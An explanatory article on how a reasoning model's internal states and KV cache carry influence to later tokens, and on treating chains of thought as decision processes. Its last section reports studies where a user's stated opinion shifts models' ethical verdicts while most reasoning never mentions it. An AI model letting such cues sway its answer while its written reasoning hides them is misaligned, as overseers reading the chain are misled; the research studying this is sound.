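# How internal states affect later tokens in a language model's chain of reasoning

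## How does a model's computation at one token reach later tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The chain can run to thousands of words, and the model produces it one token at a time. To explain why a model reached an answer, we therefore need to know how computation at an early token can affect much later ones. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, it can do so in two ways, by changing which words the model writes or by changing internal numbers that the model stores and uses again later.

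### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it samples "all", the probability of "the" at the next position is 0.77. Repeating this loop a few thousand times produces a chain of thought. The same loop then produces the final answer, and nothing in the mechanism marks where the reasoning stops.

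Each turn of the loop involves one pass through the network. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, picture the pass as a column of 12 to 96 or more stacked layers above each token. At the bottom, the program looks up the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Each layer adds something to these numbers without changing the length of the list. The list at a given layer and token position is called the hidden state, or activation. At the top, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

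Inside a layer, the feedforward block works on one position at a time. Attention is the part that brings in information from other positions. At each layer, three matrices turn the hidden state at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. Attention compares the current query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then takes a weighted sum of the values:

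$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A position's key governs how much weight later tokens give it, and its value vector is what they receive. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value of a partial chain in reinforcement learning, which is the expected outcome if the model continues from there.)

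Because attention only runs backwards, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of an earlier position. Serving software therefore computes them once and stores them in a KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cache holds the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, and that the model computes new ones only for the newest token. The software normally discards the old hidden states, so an earlier pass leaves only the token it produced and its keys and values. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) notes that each new token requires access to the whole stored sequence of keys and values.

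### Two routes forward

Suppose something changes the hidden state at layer 20 of one position in a 36-layer model. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the probabilities of the next token. If this leads the model to sample a different token, the change affects later tokens through the text, because the next pass starts from a different embedding and every later pass follows a different text. The change also affects later tokens through the cache. Layers 21 to 36 compute their keys and values at that position from the changed state, and later tokens attend to them whichever token was sampled.

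Influence through the text and influence through the cache use the same mechanism, since even a token written 500 positions ago affects the current computation only through the keys and values computed at its position. The influence went through the text if the written tokens differ between two runs and the later change depends on that difference. It went through the cache if the tokens are the same in both runs and the later computation still differs.

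The text route carries little information per token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling reduces the whole top-layer state to one token, which carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts this at about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers. A cache holds keys and values at every layer, so its raw storage per position is even larger. Keys can also change by small amounts, such as a thousandth, so the cache preserves differences of degree that are lost when the model picks a single token, such as 32 or 36.

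However, the 40,960 figure doesn't measure how much information the cache carries in an ordinary run. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a continuous vector as $d_{\mathrm{eff}} \log_2 B$, where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of usable coordinates and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values in each. This formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. In an ordinary run, most combinations can't occur, because the model computes its cache from the tokens, so there can be no more distinct caches than distinct texts. After 1,000 tokens at 15 bits each, the entire cache can carry at most 15,000 bits of information about the text, however much memory it fills.

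*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of reasoning on the idea that only the tokens persist from one pass to the next. It compares the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word before each reset. On this account, the KV cache only saves the model from recomputing what the tokens already determine. This is right as a claim about information, but the cache still affects later tokens because it holds results, such as a product or a guess, that the model computed at an earlier position and did not put into words. The model can use these results at a later token without deriving them again, and a reader of the text will not see them. The tokens also stop determining the state if someone edits the model's internals. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026), for example, describes agents that modify their active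 cache while leaving the token sequence unchanged.

An experiment in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) separates the effect of the written text from that of stored keys and values. Huang and Liu asked the model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and raised a single internal number at the position just before the answer. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Both runs wrote "1" first, and the edit had ended before the model processed that digit, so the text could not explain why the second digit differed. The difference had to come through stored keys and values. Huang and Liu traced part of the effect by copying selected cache entries between runs. They had chosen this case because the edit changed the answer. On one other prompt, the same edit changed the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17.

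The cache route is also limited, because it carries information only to higher layers. Layer $\ell$ of a new token can use only what earlier positions computed below layer $\ell$. In the 36-layer example, later tokens can use a result that first appears at layer 30 only from layer 31 on, which leaves six layers to process it. The top layer's output never enters the cache. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) relies on this restriction in an experiment much like Huang and Liu's. It makes the edit after layer 43 at the last position before a number and supplies the same first digit to both runs. Cache entries up to layer 43 cannot contain any trace of the edit, so any effect on the next position must come through the layers above.

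A cached state can stay readable for thousands of tokens, but a calculation carried through the cache moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later position, so it soon runs out of layers. For a result to go through all the layers again, the model has to write it as a token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds on the longest sequence of elementary operations that a model can perform without passing through a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$ at text length $T$, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Longer serial calculations must therefore pass through written tokens, although the bound leaves room for a lot of computation between one token and the next.

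This wiring is a design choice. Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter transformers that feed the top hidden state back into the bottom layer along with the sampled token. These models matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes an older method, Coconut, which drops the token at some or all reasoning positions and feeds back only the hidden state. For such models, many of the conclusions that depend on the text route being narrow would need rethinking.

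### A short arithmetic chain

A word problem in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook asks how many slices of pizza Albert eats if he finishes two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each. A model might write "2 × 16 = 32, 2 × 8 = 16, 32 + 16 = 48." For simplicity, we treat each number and each sign as one token. The pass at each position generates the next token, so the model computes 32 at the first equals sign. The keys and values from that computation are also stored there, one position before the number itself. The cache column below lists plausible contents, because the written chain doesn't show what the cache actually holds.

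| Pass at | Token drawn | Through the text | Through the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" after 2 × 16 | 32 | The number 32, as fresh input to the bottom layer | Partial products, and how close a rival such as 36 came |
| "=" after 2 × 8 | 16 | The number 16 | Working for 2 × 8, perhaps an early estimate of the total |
| "32" in the last line | + | The decision to add | The link between this 32 and the large pizzas |
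| "=" after 32 + 16 | 48 | The number 48, which the final answer repeats | Working for the sum, and how firmly it favoured 48 |

Suppose the pass at the first equals sign gives 32 a probability of 0.90 and 36 a probability of 0.10, and a small edit to the hidden state changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. If a researcher reruns the chain 100 times with the same random draws, about 98 runs produce the same token as before. The other two produce 36 instead of 32 and end at 52 unless the model corrects the error. Someone who looked at one run would probably conclude that the edit did nothing, but over many runs it lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

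In the 98 unchanged runs, the text route carried nothing, but the stored keys and values at the first equals sign still differ slightly. When the model reaches the final sum, attention can draw on both the written 32 and the equals sign before it. Whether the altered keys and values matter depends on how much weight attention gives them and on what the layers above do with the result.

There is decent evidence that written numbers carry intermediate results to later tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that, in multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming, removing tokens that held no intermediate result did not hurt performance. Replacing intermediate values with random ones showed that the final output depended on them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes one mechanism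 that could be responsible. Some attention heads, which other researchers have named iteration heads, attend to the model's earlier output and carry interim results forward. For example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

### Components and the tools for studying them

Here, a *component* is one coordinate of a hidden state or one feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Many papers call a single coordinate a neuron, usually meaning one in the inner layer of a feedforward block. Huang and Liu's neuron is a number $z$ of this kind. The block multiplies $z$ by a fixed vector $v$ and adds the result, $zv$, to the running hidden state.

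Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any one moment. Each number corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, called a *feature*. *WriteSAE* (2026) amplified features active at sentence boundaries in a model that keeps a recurrent stored state, which cut the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. The researchers chose that amplification strength after seeing results for several, though the effect survived a correction for having tried four.

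A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from hidden states. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, predict a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but later computation may not use it. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, therefore counts probes as representational evidence and reserves "causal" for interventions such as patching.

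*Attribution* assigns shares of a result to the inputs, steps or components behind it. A common shortcut multiplies the difference in a component's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the result changes with that activation. This gives a first-order estimate, which can differ from other estimates. The neuron that Huang and Liu edited came first in their gradient ranking but 31st in a ranking by direct effect on the answer's first digit.

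*Ablation* tests such a candidate by setting its activation to zero, or to an average, and observing how the model's output changes. The university course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) use a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and ended in a year starting with "17". Zeroing the output of one component lowers the probability that the model continues with "35" from 0.40 to 0.15. Ablation can also reveal that a component was suppressing an output. When Huang and Liu zeroed their neuron and asked for a number between 1 and 40 in new wordings, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 0.02 to 0.77.

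*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run, which gives the model a realistic value instead of an artificial zero. If the result moves towards the other run's result, the swapped activation carried information that contributed to the difference between the two. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) patches the KV cache by copying the stored states at chosen positions from one run into another.

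Most of these tools were developed to explain a single pass that predicts a single token, such as the last two digits in the war example. That pass was the whole computation when a model answered in one word, but a chain of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 passes, with a random draw after each. Gradients can flow through the layers and the cache, but the draw of a discrete token has no derivative, so an attribution that follows gradients through a finished chain doesn't account for what else the model might have written. One challenge for interpretability, according to Levy and colleagues, is that its methods must account for many cycles of computation, while so far they have mostly explained one.

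## How can a chain of reasoning be treated as a series of decisions?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, typically uses a Markov decision process to describe a task with many steps and a single result at the end. At each step, the process is in some state, an agent takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Developers use this framework when they train language models to reason. It also helps explain what a trained model does, because it gives an exact meaning to the claim that one token made a right answer more likely.

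### Text as a decision process

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition appends it to the current state, giving $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token. In the pizza problem, one state is the question followed by "2 × 16 =". The action is "32", and the next state is the same text with "32" added to the end.

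This transition is deterministic, so when a model writes a chain of thought without outside input, all the randomness comes from sampling tokens. For a robot, the environment also adds randomness, since an object may or may not slip when the gripper closes. If the model can call a search engine or talk to a user, the transition is no longer deterministic, because it also adds text that the model did not write.

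The reward usually comes once, at the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the common setup, in which every token before the last earns zero and the final reward is not discounted for arriving late. Reinforcement learning often needs a discount to keep infinite sums finite, but none is needed here because a text always ends. For a mathematics problem, the reward $R$ is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

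Using a different reward changes which tokens count as important. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 at every position from the first correct solution onwards. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves the problem at token 400 scores 601, and one that solves it at token 900 scores 101. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both would score the same, so a 500-token detour would not affect the score.

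### Value and advantage

The value of a partial chain is the expected outcome if the model continues from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

The value $V(s)$ is the expected outcome if the model continues as usual from state $s$. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V(s)$ is the probability that the model will end up right. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected outcome if the model takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

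For text, this simplifies. Taking an action leads to exactly one next state and earns nothing before the end, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is just the value of the next state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, accordingly compute the advantage as a change in value. If we set the value of a finished chain equal to its outcome, then

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t = R - V(s_0)$$

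The advantages add up this way because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. If a model starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem, the advantages along its chain add up to 0.6 when it succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example solution in which a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always finished correctly after that step. In a sample of competition problems, they found that most steps had little or no advantage.

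The sum is a poor check on estimated advantages, because any series of numbers that ends at $R$ telescopes in the same way, even if the others are random guesses. This matters for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that gets its values from a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that such networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps, so they replaced the network with averages over repeated rollouts.

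True values have another property that guesses generally lack. Averaging $Q(s,a)$ over the model's own choices gives back $V(s)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[A_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\bigl(Q(s_t,a) - V(s_t)\bigr) = 0$$

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The current value already accounts for everything the model is likely to do next, good and bad, so it already includes any predictable improvement. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the martingale property to analyse the training of robots.

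The zero average applies only to on-policy text where nobody has selected the chains by outcome. The advantages in a successful chain sum to $1 - V(s_0)$, which is never negative, so someone who studies only correct solutions will find that the average step helps, whatever the steps contain. The property also depends on how the program draws tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole chain, so the value is 0 or 1 from the start and every advantage along the chain is zero.

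The zero average also limits how much the value can move. Since each change has mean zero given the past, changes at different steps are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the outcome. For a right-or-wrong outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t A_t^2\Bigr] = V(s_0)\,\bigl(1 - V(s_0)\bigr) \le 0.25$$

In chains of 1,000 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage of a token is therefore at most about 0.016. Either nearly every token matters very little, or a few matter a lot and the rest hardly at all, and the formula doesn't determine which.

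### A choice between two methods

Suppose a model starts a problem by picking method A with probability 0.6 or method B with probability 0.4. Method A leads to the right answer 90% of the time and method B 30% of the time. The starting value is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. Picking A raises the value to 0.90, an advantage of +0.24. Picking B lowers it to 0.30, an advantage of −0.36. The two advantages average to zero when weighted by the probability of each choice.

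If we treat everything after the choice as one further step, there are four possible rollouts:

| Method | Answer | Probability | Advantage of the choice | Advantage of the rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.54 | +0.24 | +0.10 | +0.34 |
| A | Wrong | 0.06 | +0.24 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| B | Right | 0.12 | −0.36 | +0.70 | +0.34 |
| B | Wrong | 0.28 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.66 |

In the second row the model made the better choice and still failed, because it lost 0.90 later. The result "wrong" would record only the failure, but the table records the better choice too. The outcome has a variance of $0.66 \times 0.34 = 0.2244$, and the squares show that the choice of method accounts for 0.0864 of it, or about 39%. The rest depends on how well the model carries out the method.

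### The policy gradient

Advantages describe a model's choices. To improve the model, or to find what inside it produces those choices, we need to know how the expected outcome $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$ responds to a small change in the model. This is hard to calculate directly, because neither the draw of a token nor a checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a useful derivative.

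The policy gradient avoids both problems by differentiating probabilities. For a given prompt, the probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product of token probabilities, because each transition is certain:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

A finished text is right or wrong whatever the weights are, so $R(\tau)$ does not depend on $\theta$, and only $p_\theta$ needs a derivative. Using the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum, we get

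$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

This is an average over rollouts, so a program can estimate it from a sample. The checker only has to return a number. Shen and colleagues give the derivation for decision processes in general, where the product also contains the environment's transition probabilities. Even when the transitions are random, these probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the model's weights.

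Any amount that is already fixed before the model draws $a_t$ can be subtracted from $R$ without changing the average. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting $V(s_t)$ at each step, and averaging over what happens after it, puts the advantage in place of the outcome:

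$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

We can check this on the two methods. Let $z$ be the logit of method A, which is its score before the softmax, and suppose that $z$ affects only the choice and not how well the model carries it out. The direct calculation starts from $J = 0.3 + 0.6\,\pi_A$. The softmax gives $d\pi_A/dz = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so $dJ/dz = 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.144$. For the policy gradient we need the derivatives of the log-probabilities, which are $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for A and $-0.6$ for B. Then

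$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.24 \;+\; 0.4 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.36) = 0.0576 + 0.0864 = 0.144$$

The answers agree. More than half of the gradient comes from rollouts that use method B, although the model picks it less often.

A gradient is accurate only for small changes. If $z$ rises by 0.1, the gradient estimate of the success rate rises from 0.66 to 0.6744, close to the exact figure of 0.6742. If $z$ rises by 3, the estimate is 1.09, which is impossible. The true figure is 0.88, because the success rate can't exceed the 0.90 that method A achieves.

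A gradient estimate has the same average whether we weight it by the raw outcome or by the advantage of the choice, but it is much noisier with the outcome. In this example, an estimate from one rollout has a variance of 0.109 with the outcome and 0.0035 with the advantage. Someone who already knew the advantages would need about one thirtieth as many rollouts for the same precision, though finding the advantages also takes rollouts.

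### One score for a whole response

Many developers skip advantages for individual tokens. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The group-relative advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the response gets this same number. If seven out of ten responses are right, each token in a right response gets +0.65 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.53. If all ten are right, or all ten are wrong, every token gets zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

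In a rollout where the model picked method A and then made a mistake, GRPO gives the choice of A a weight of −1.53, although its true advantage was +0.24. This is tolerable in training because method A also appears in many correct responses and the errors largely average out. But we can learn almost nothing about a token's effect from its group-relative advantage in a single chain. Zhao and colleagues point out that dividing by $\sigma$ and by the length of the response can also make the expected update differ from the true gradient of success.

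Zhao and colleagues wanted to reduce the noise in failed attempts. In one, a robot drops a hammer and keeps trying to pick it up until it runs out of time. GRPO penalises these recovery efforts as heavily as the drop. They trained a vision model to find the last visible error from which the robot did not recover, and removed the penalty from everything after it. Across seven tasks, the average success rate was higher than with ordinary GRPO. The method still does not measure advantages, and because it uses the whole video to choose the cut-off, it can bias the gradient.

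### Where hidden states fit

So far, the state has been only the text. This is enough for an unmodified model because the text determines the cache. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on this when they return to the middle of a solution by feeding the partial text back into the model.

In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t; h_t)$, listing the hidden states $h_t$ separately from the text $s_t$. In an ordinary run, $h_t$ adds no information beyond the text. The notation is useful because it shows where an intervention would enter, and because the policy gradient can also be taken with respect to $h_t$ instead of the weights.

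After someone edits an activation, the text alone is no longer a complete state. The same text can lead to different probabilities, as in Huang and Liu's experiment, so it no longer has a single value. The state must instead be the pair $(x_t, C_t)$, where $x_t$ is the text and $C_t$ contains the cache and the hidden states of the pass in progress. The transition appends a token to the text and its keys and values to the cache. The transition is still deterministic, so value and advantage keep their definitions on the larger state.

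The edit itself needs a term of its own. The model did not draw it from its own probabilities, so it isn't an action. If the edit comes after $k$ tokens and changes $C_k$ to $\tilde{C}_k$, the sum along the chain becomes

$$R - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t + \bigl[V(x_k, \tilde{C}_k) - V(x_k, C_k)\bigr]$$

The model's own choices still have an expected advantage of zero at each step. The term in brackets, which can have any average, is the total effect of the edit on the expected outcome, through both the text and the cache.

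If a researcher edits one activation, lets the model write 20 more tokens, and then pastes the text into a fresh run to estimate the text's value, the fresh run computes a new cache without the edit. The edit can then affect the estimate only through the 20 tokens. To keep its influence through the cache, the researcher has to carry over the edited run's cache as well. This problem does not arise if the edit is a permanent rule, such as multiplying one neuron by 1.5 at every position including the prompt, because that amounts to a new model and the text determines its cache.

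### Tokens, steps or whole responses

We can choose how much of a response to treat as one decision. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines two versions. In the first, each token is an action. In the second, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so the episode ends after one step. *GPG* (Mao, Dong and Dou, 2025) shows that these are the extremes of a range, since a response can be divided into any number of consecutive segments, each treated as one action. The policy gradient keeps the same form because the probability of a segment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

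Advantages add up in the same way, so the advantage of a step is the sum of the advantages of its tokens. Larger units therefore take less computation to measure, since a researcher needs values only at the boundaries. Kazemnejad and colleagues use one advantage for all the tokens in a reasoning step for this reason. However, opposite effects inside a step can cancel. If a model writes a wrong number, losing 0.3, and corrects it in the same sentence, gaining 0.3, the sentence has an advantage of zero, while measuring each token would reveal a serious error and a recovery. With the whole response as the unit, the only advantage left is $R - V(s_0)$, which can't be used to locate errors or recoveries within the response.

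Where to divide a chain of reasoning is partly a matter of convenience. Mao and colleagues suggest dividing it at the tags around tool calls, at line breaks, or at tokens where the model is very uncertain. They tested tool tags by training models to use a search engine and a code interpreter, sampling several continuations from the boundaries. Averaged over ten benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.3 when trained this way and 56.5 when trained with GRPO. A Llama model of similar size scored 55.3 and 51.1. Segments of intermediate length seem to help a little in training, although the branched sampling may account for some of the gain.

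For studying hidden states, the token is a better unit of decision than the step. If each step is 30 tokens long, any influence that travels through the cache from the first token to the last stays within the step, so an analysis of how one step affects the next leaves it out.

### Is the decision process degenerate?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this way of modelling text is only formally a decision process. It assumes that the state is just a record of past actions and that training divides the final reward equally among all the tokens. In an ordinary decision process, an agent acts in a world that responds to it. Here, on their account, the model assembles an answer piece by piece and then receives one score. They therefore see the problem as a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, chooses one action and collects a reward. The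 prompt is the situation, and each possible response is an action.

If so, a much simpler method should work as well as GRPO. Samineni and colleagues sampled responses from the model, used a program to mark them right or wrong, and then raised the probability of the tokens in right responses and lowered it in wrong ones, with equal weights. On grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with this method and 92.1% with GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to hit a target, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored about 38% with either method, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% with the simple method and 71.4% with GRPO.

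They also explain why models trained with GRPO write longer responses. GRPO gives a wrong response a fixed total penalty and spreads it over the response's tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token response, so training favours long wrong responses over short ones. On Countdown, wrong responses became much longer during training, while right ones grew only slightly. Some of the extra length that developers have taken for deeper reasoning may come from the way GRPO divides the penalty.

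I find the criticism of equal credit convincing, but it applies to GRPO, not to the decision process. The simple method also fits the decision framework, since raising the log-probability of right samples and lowering that of wrong ones is a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. The framework doesn't require equal credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the same states and final reward and changed only how they estimated the advantage of each step, which they did properly. Their models scored higher than those trained with PPO, GRPO and other methods on two sets of mathematics problems, and reached the other methods' best scores up to three times faster. Samineni and colleagues found no benefit from PPO, which also gives different tokens different credit, but the poor value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues documented could explain that.

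The bandit description is correct for the total score. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem that needs only the reward of the complete response and can still model information about individual tokens. This fits the derivation above, where a single final $R$ produced a gradient at every token. But a bandit has no intermediate states, so it can't represent the drop in the model's chances from 0.66 to 0.30 when it picked method B. Whether or not a training method uses those chances, anyone can measure them by stopping the chain at that point and letting the model continue. We need only these intermediate states and their chances to explain a chain. Deterministic transitions help because they add no outside randomness to the effects of the model's choices.

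Another problem is that a record of past actions can be complete but still hard to use. In a sliding-block puzzle, the next move depends on the current board, and a model given only the starting board and a list of moves has to work out the current one. This resembles a partially observable decision process, in which an agent never sees the true state and has to infer it from its observations. The resemblance is loose because the starting board and the moves fully determine the current board, which the model only has to calculate. The term fits an edited model better, at least from a reader's point of view, because part of that model's state is in the cache and the reader sees only the text.

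In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) measured how much worse a model performs when it isn't given the current state. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on grid puzzles using the starting board and past moves, and another using only the current board. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the first version solved about 2% of test puzzles and the second solved 76%. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the figures were 0.1% and 75%. Models that received both the current board and the whole history solved 57% on Sokoban and 44% on Futoshiki, so most of the gain came from supplying the current board and the rest from leaving out the history.

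Yuan and Xie also gave both versions the exact advantage of each move under perfect play. Even with this better credit for individual moves, the version with the board did better on every puzzle. They attribute the difference to generalisation: many different series of moves lead to the same board, and a model given only the moves has to learn separately that they are equivalent.

However, these models had to give each move without any chain of thought. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because a model allowed to reason in words tends to work out future boards that way, which would have spoiled the comparison. A written chain of thought can therefore supply some of the missing state. Once the model has written down the current board, it can use that record directly when generating later tokens instead of reconstructing the board from the moves.

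## What do internal states carry forward that the written reasoning does not show?

After an ordinary run, anyone who has the model, the prompt and the written chain can recompute every stored state, but someone who only reads the chain can't. Suppose a remark in the prompt makes a model favour one side of an argument, and the model then writes a page of reasons without mentioning the remark. Someone who reads only that page won't see the remark's influence. Researchers test whether stored states carry effects like this by changing the states while keeping the words the same.

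### A suggestion that the reasoning rarely mentions

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) studied a remark of this kind. Two models read stories from Scruples, a collection of ethical disputes with a community's verdict on each, and were asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" just before the question. Accuracy here means agreement with the community's verdict.

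| Model | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with it | Responses that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.2% | 72.6% | At least 4 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 62.5% | At least 113 of 500 |

Im and colleagues counted mentions by searching for words such as "user" and "suggest" and then reading the matches, so the counts are minimums. The mentions they found for Gemma are too rare to account for its loss of 3.6 percentage points. The comparison is less informative for the DeepSeek model, because it mentioned the suggestion in 22.6% of responses, and those responses alone could account for its net loss of 9.8 points. Some responses may also leave out the suggestion because it did not affect the answer.

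To look for silent influence directly, Im and colleagues ran the model over the same response twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it, and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They did this for a response the model had written without the suggestion and for one it had written with it. Since the response is identical in the two runs, any difference in the probabilities must come through the stored keys and values.

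This comparison measures how much the suggestion matters at each point, but it doesn't show which stored states carry the effect. Im and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate the suggestion from inside the model. At every position $j$, the network takes the hidden state $h_j$ from a middle layer and adds a correction, giving $h'_j = h_j + F_\theta(h_j)$. Its training goal was to make a run without the suggestion produce the probabilities of a run with it, or the reverse. They measured the remaining mismatch by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart:

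$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{average divergence with the edit}}{\text{average divergence without it}}$$

In the DeepSeek model, the edit recovered 47.8% of the difference in output. Im and colleagues also trained a version of the edit to reproduce the other run's hidden states instead of its output, a more common goal in interpretability work. This version matched the hidden states better but recovered only 20.4% of the difference in output. In Gemma, it could leave the output further from the target than making no edit. Much of what a suggestion changes inside a model seems to have little effect on what the model writes next.

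They then estimated how much of the recovery came from each position's correction by averaging gradients along a path from no edit to the full edit. To check these estimated shares, they removed corrections one at a time. In samples of ten corrections per response, half chosen for their large shares, the median correlation between a correction's share and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. The correlation was lower across all tokens, so the method is better at finding the few large contributions than at ranking the rest.

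### Line breaks, indents and the question

The large shares fell mostly on the words of the question and on whitespace and punctuation. Words such as "Analyze", which we might expect to matter in the reasoning, were not among the most frequent. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were in the top 5% of positions, about six times the rate expected by chance.

The DeepSeek model's results support this pattern less well. Full stops scored in the top 5% in 5.3% of their occurrences and commas in 4.3%, about the rate expected by chance. They appear on the list of frequent high-scoring tokens mainly because a long response contains so many of them. The words "wrong" (34.1%) and "author" (22.8%), which both occur in the question, reached the top 5% much more often.

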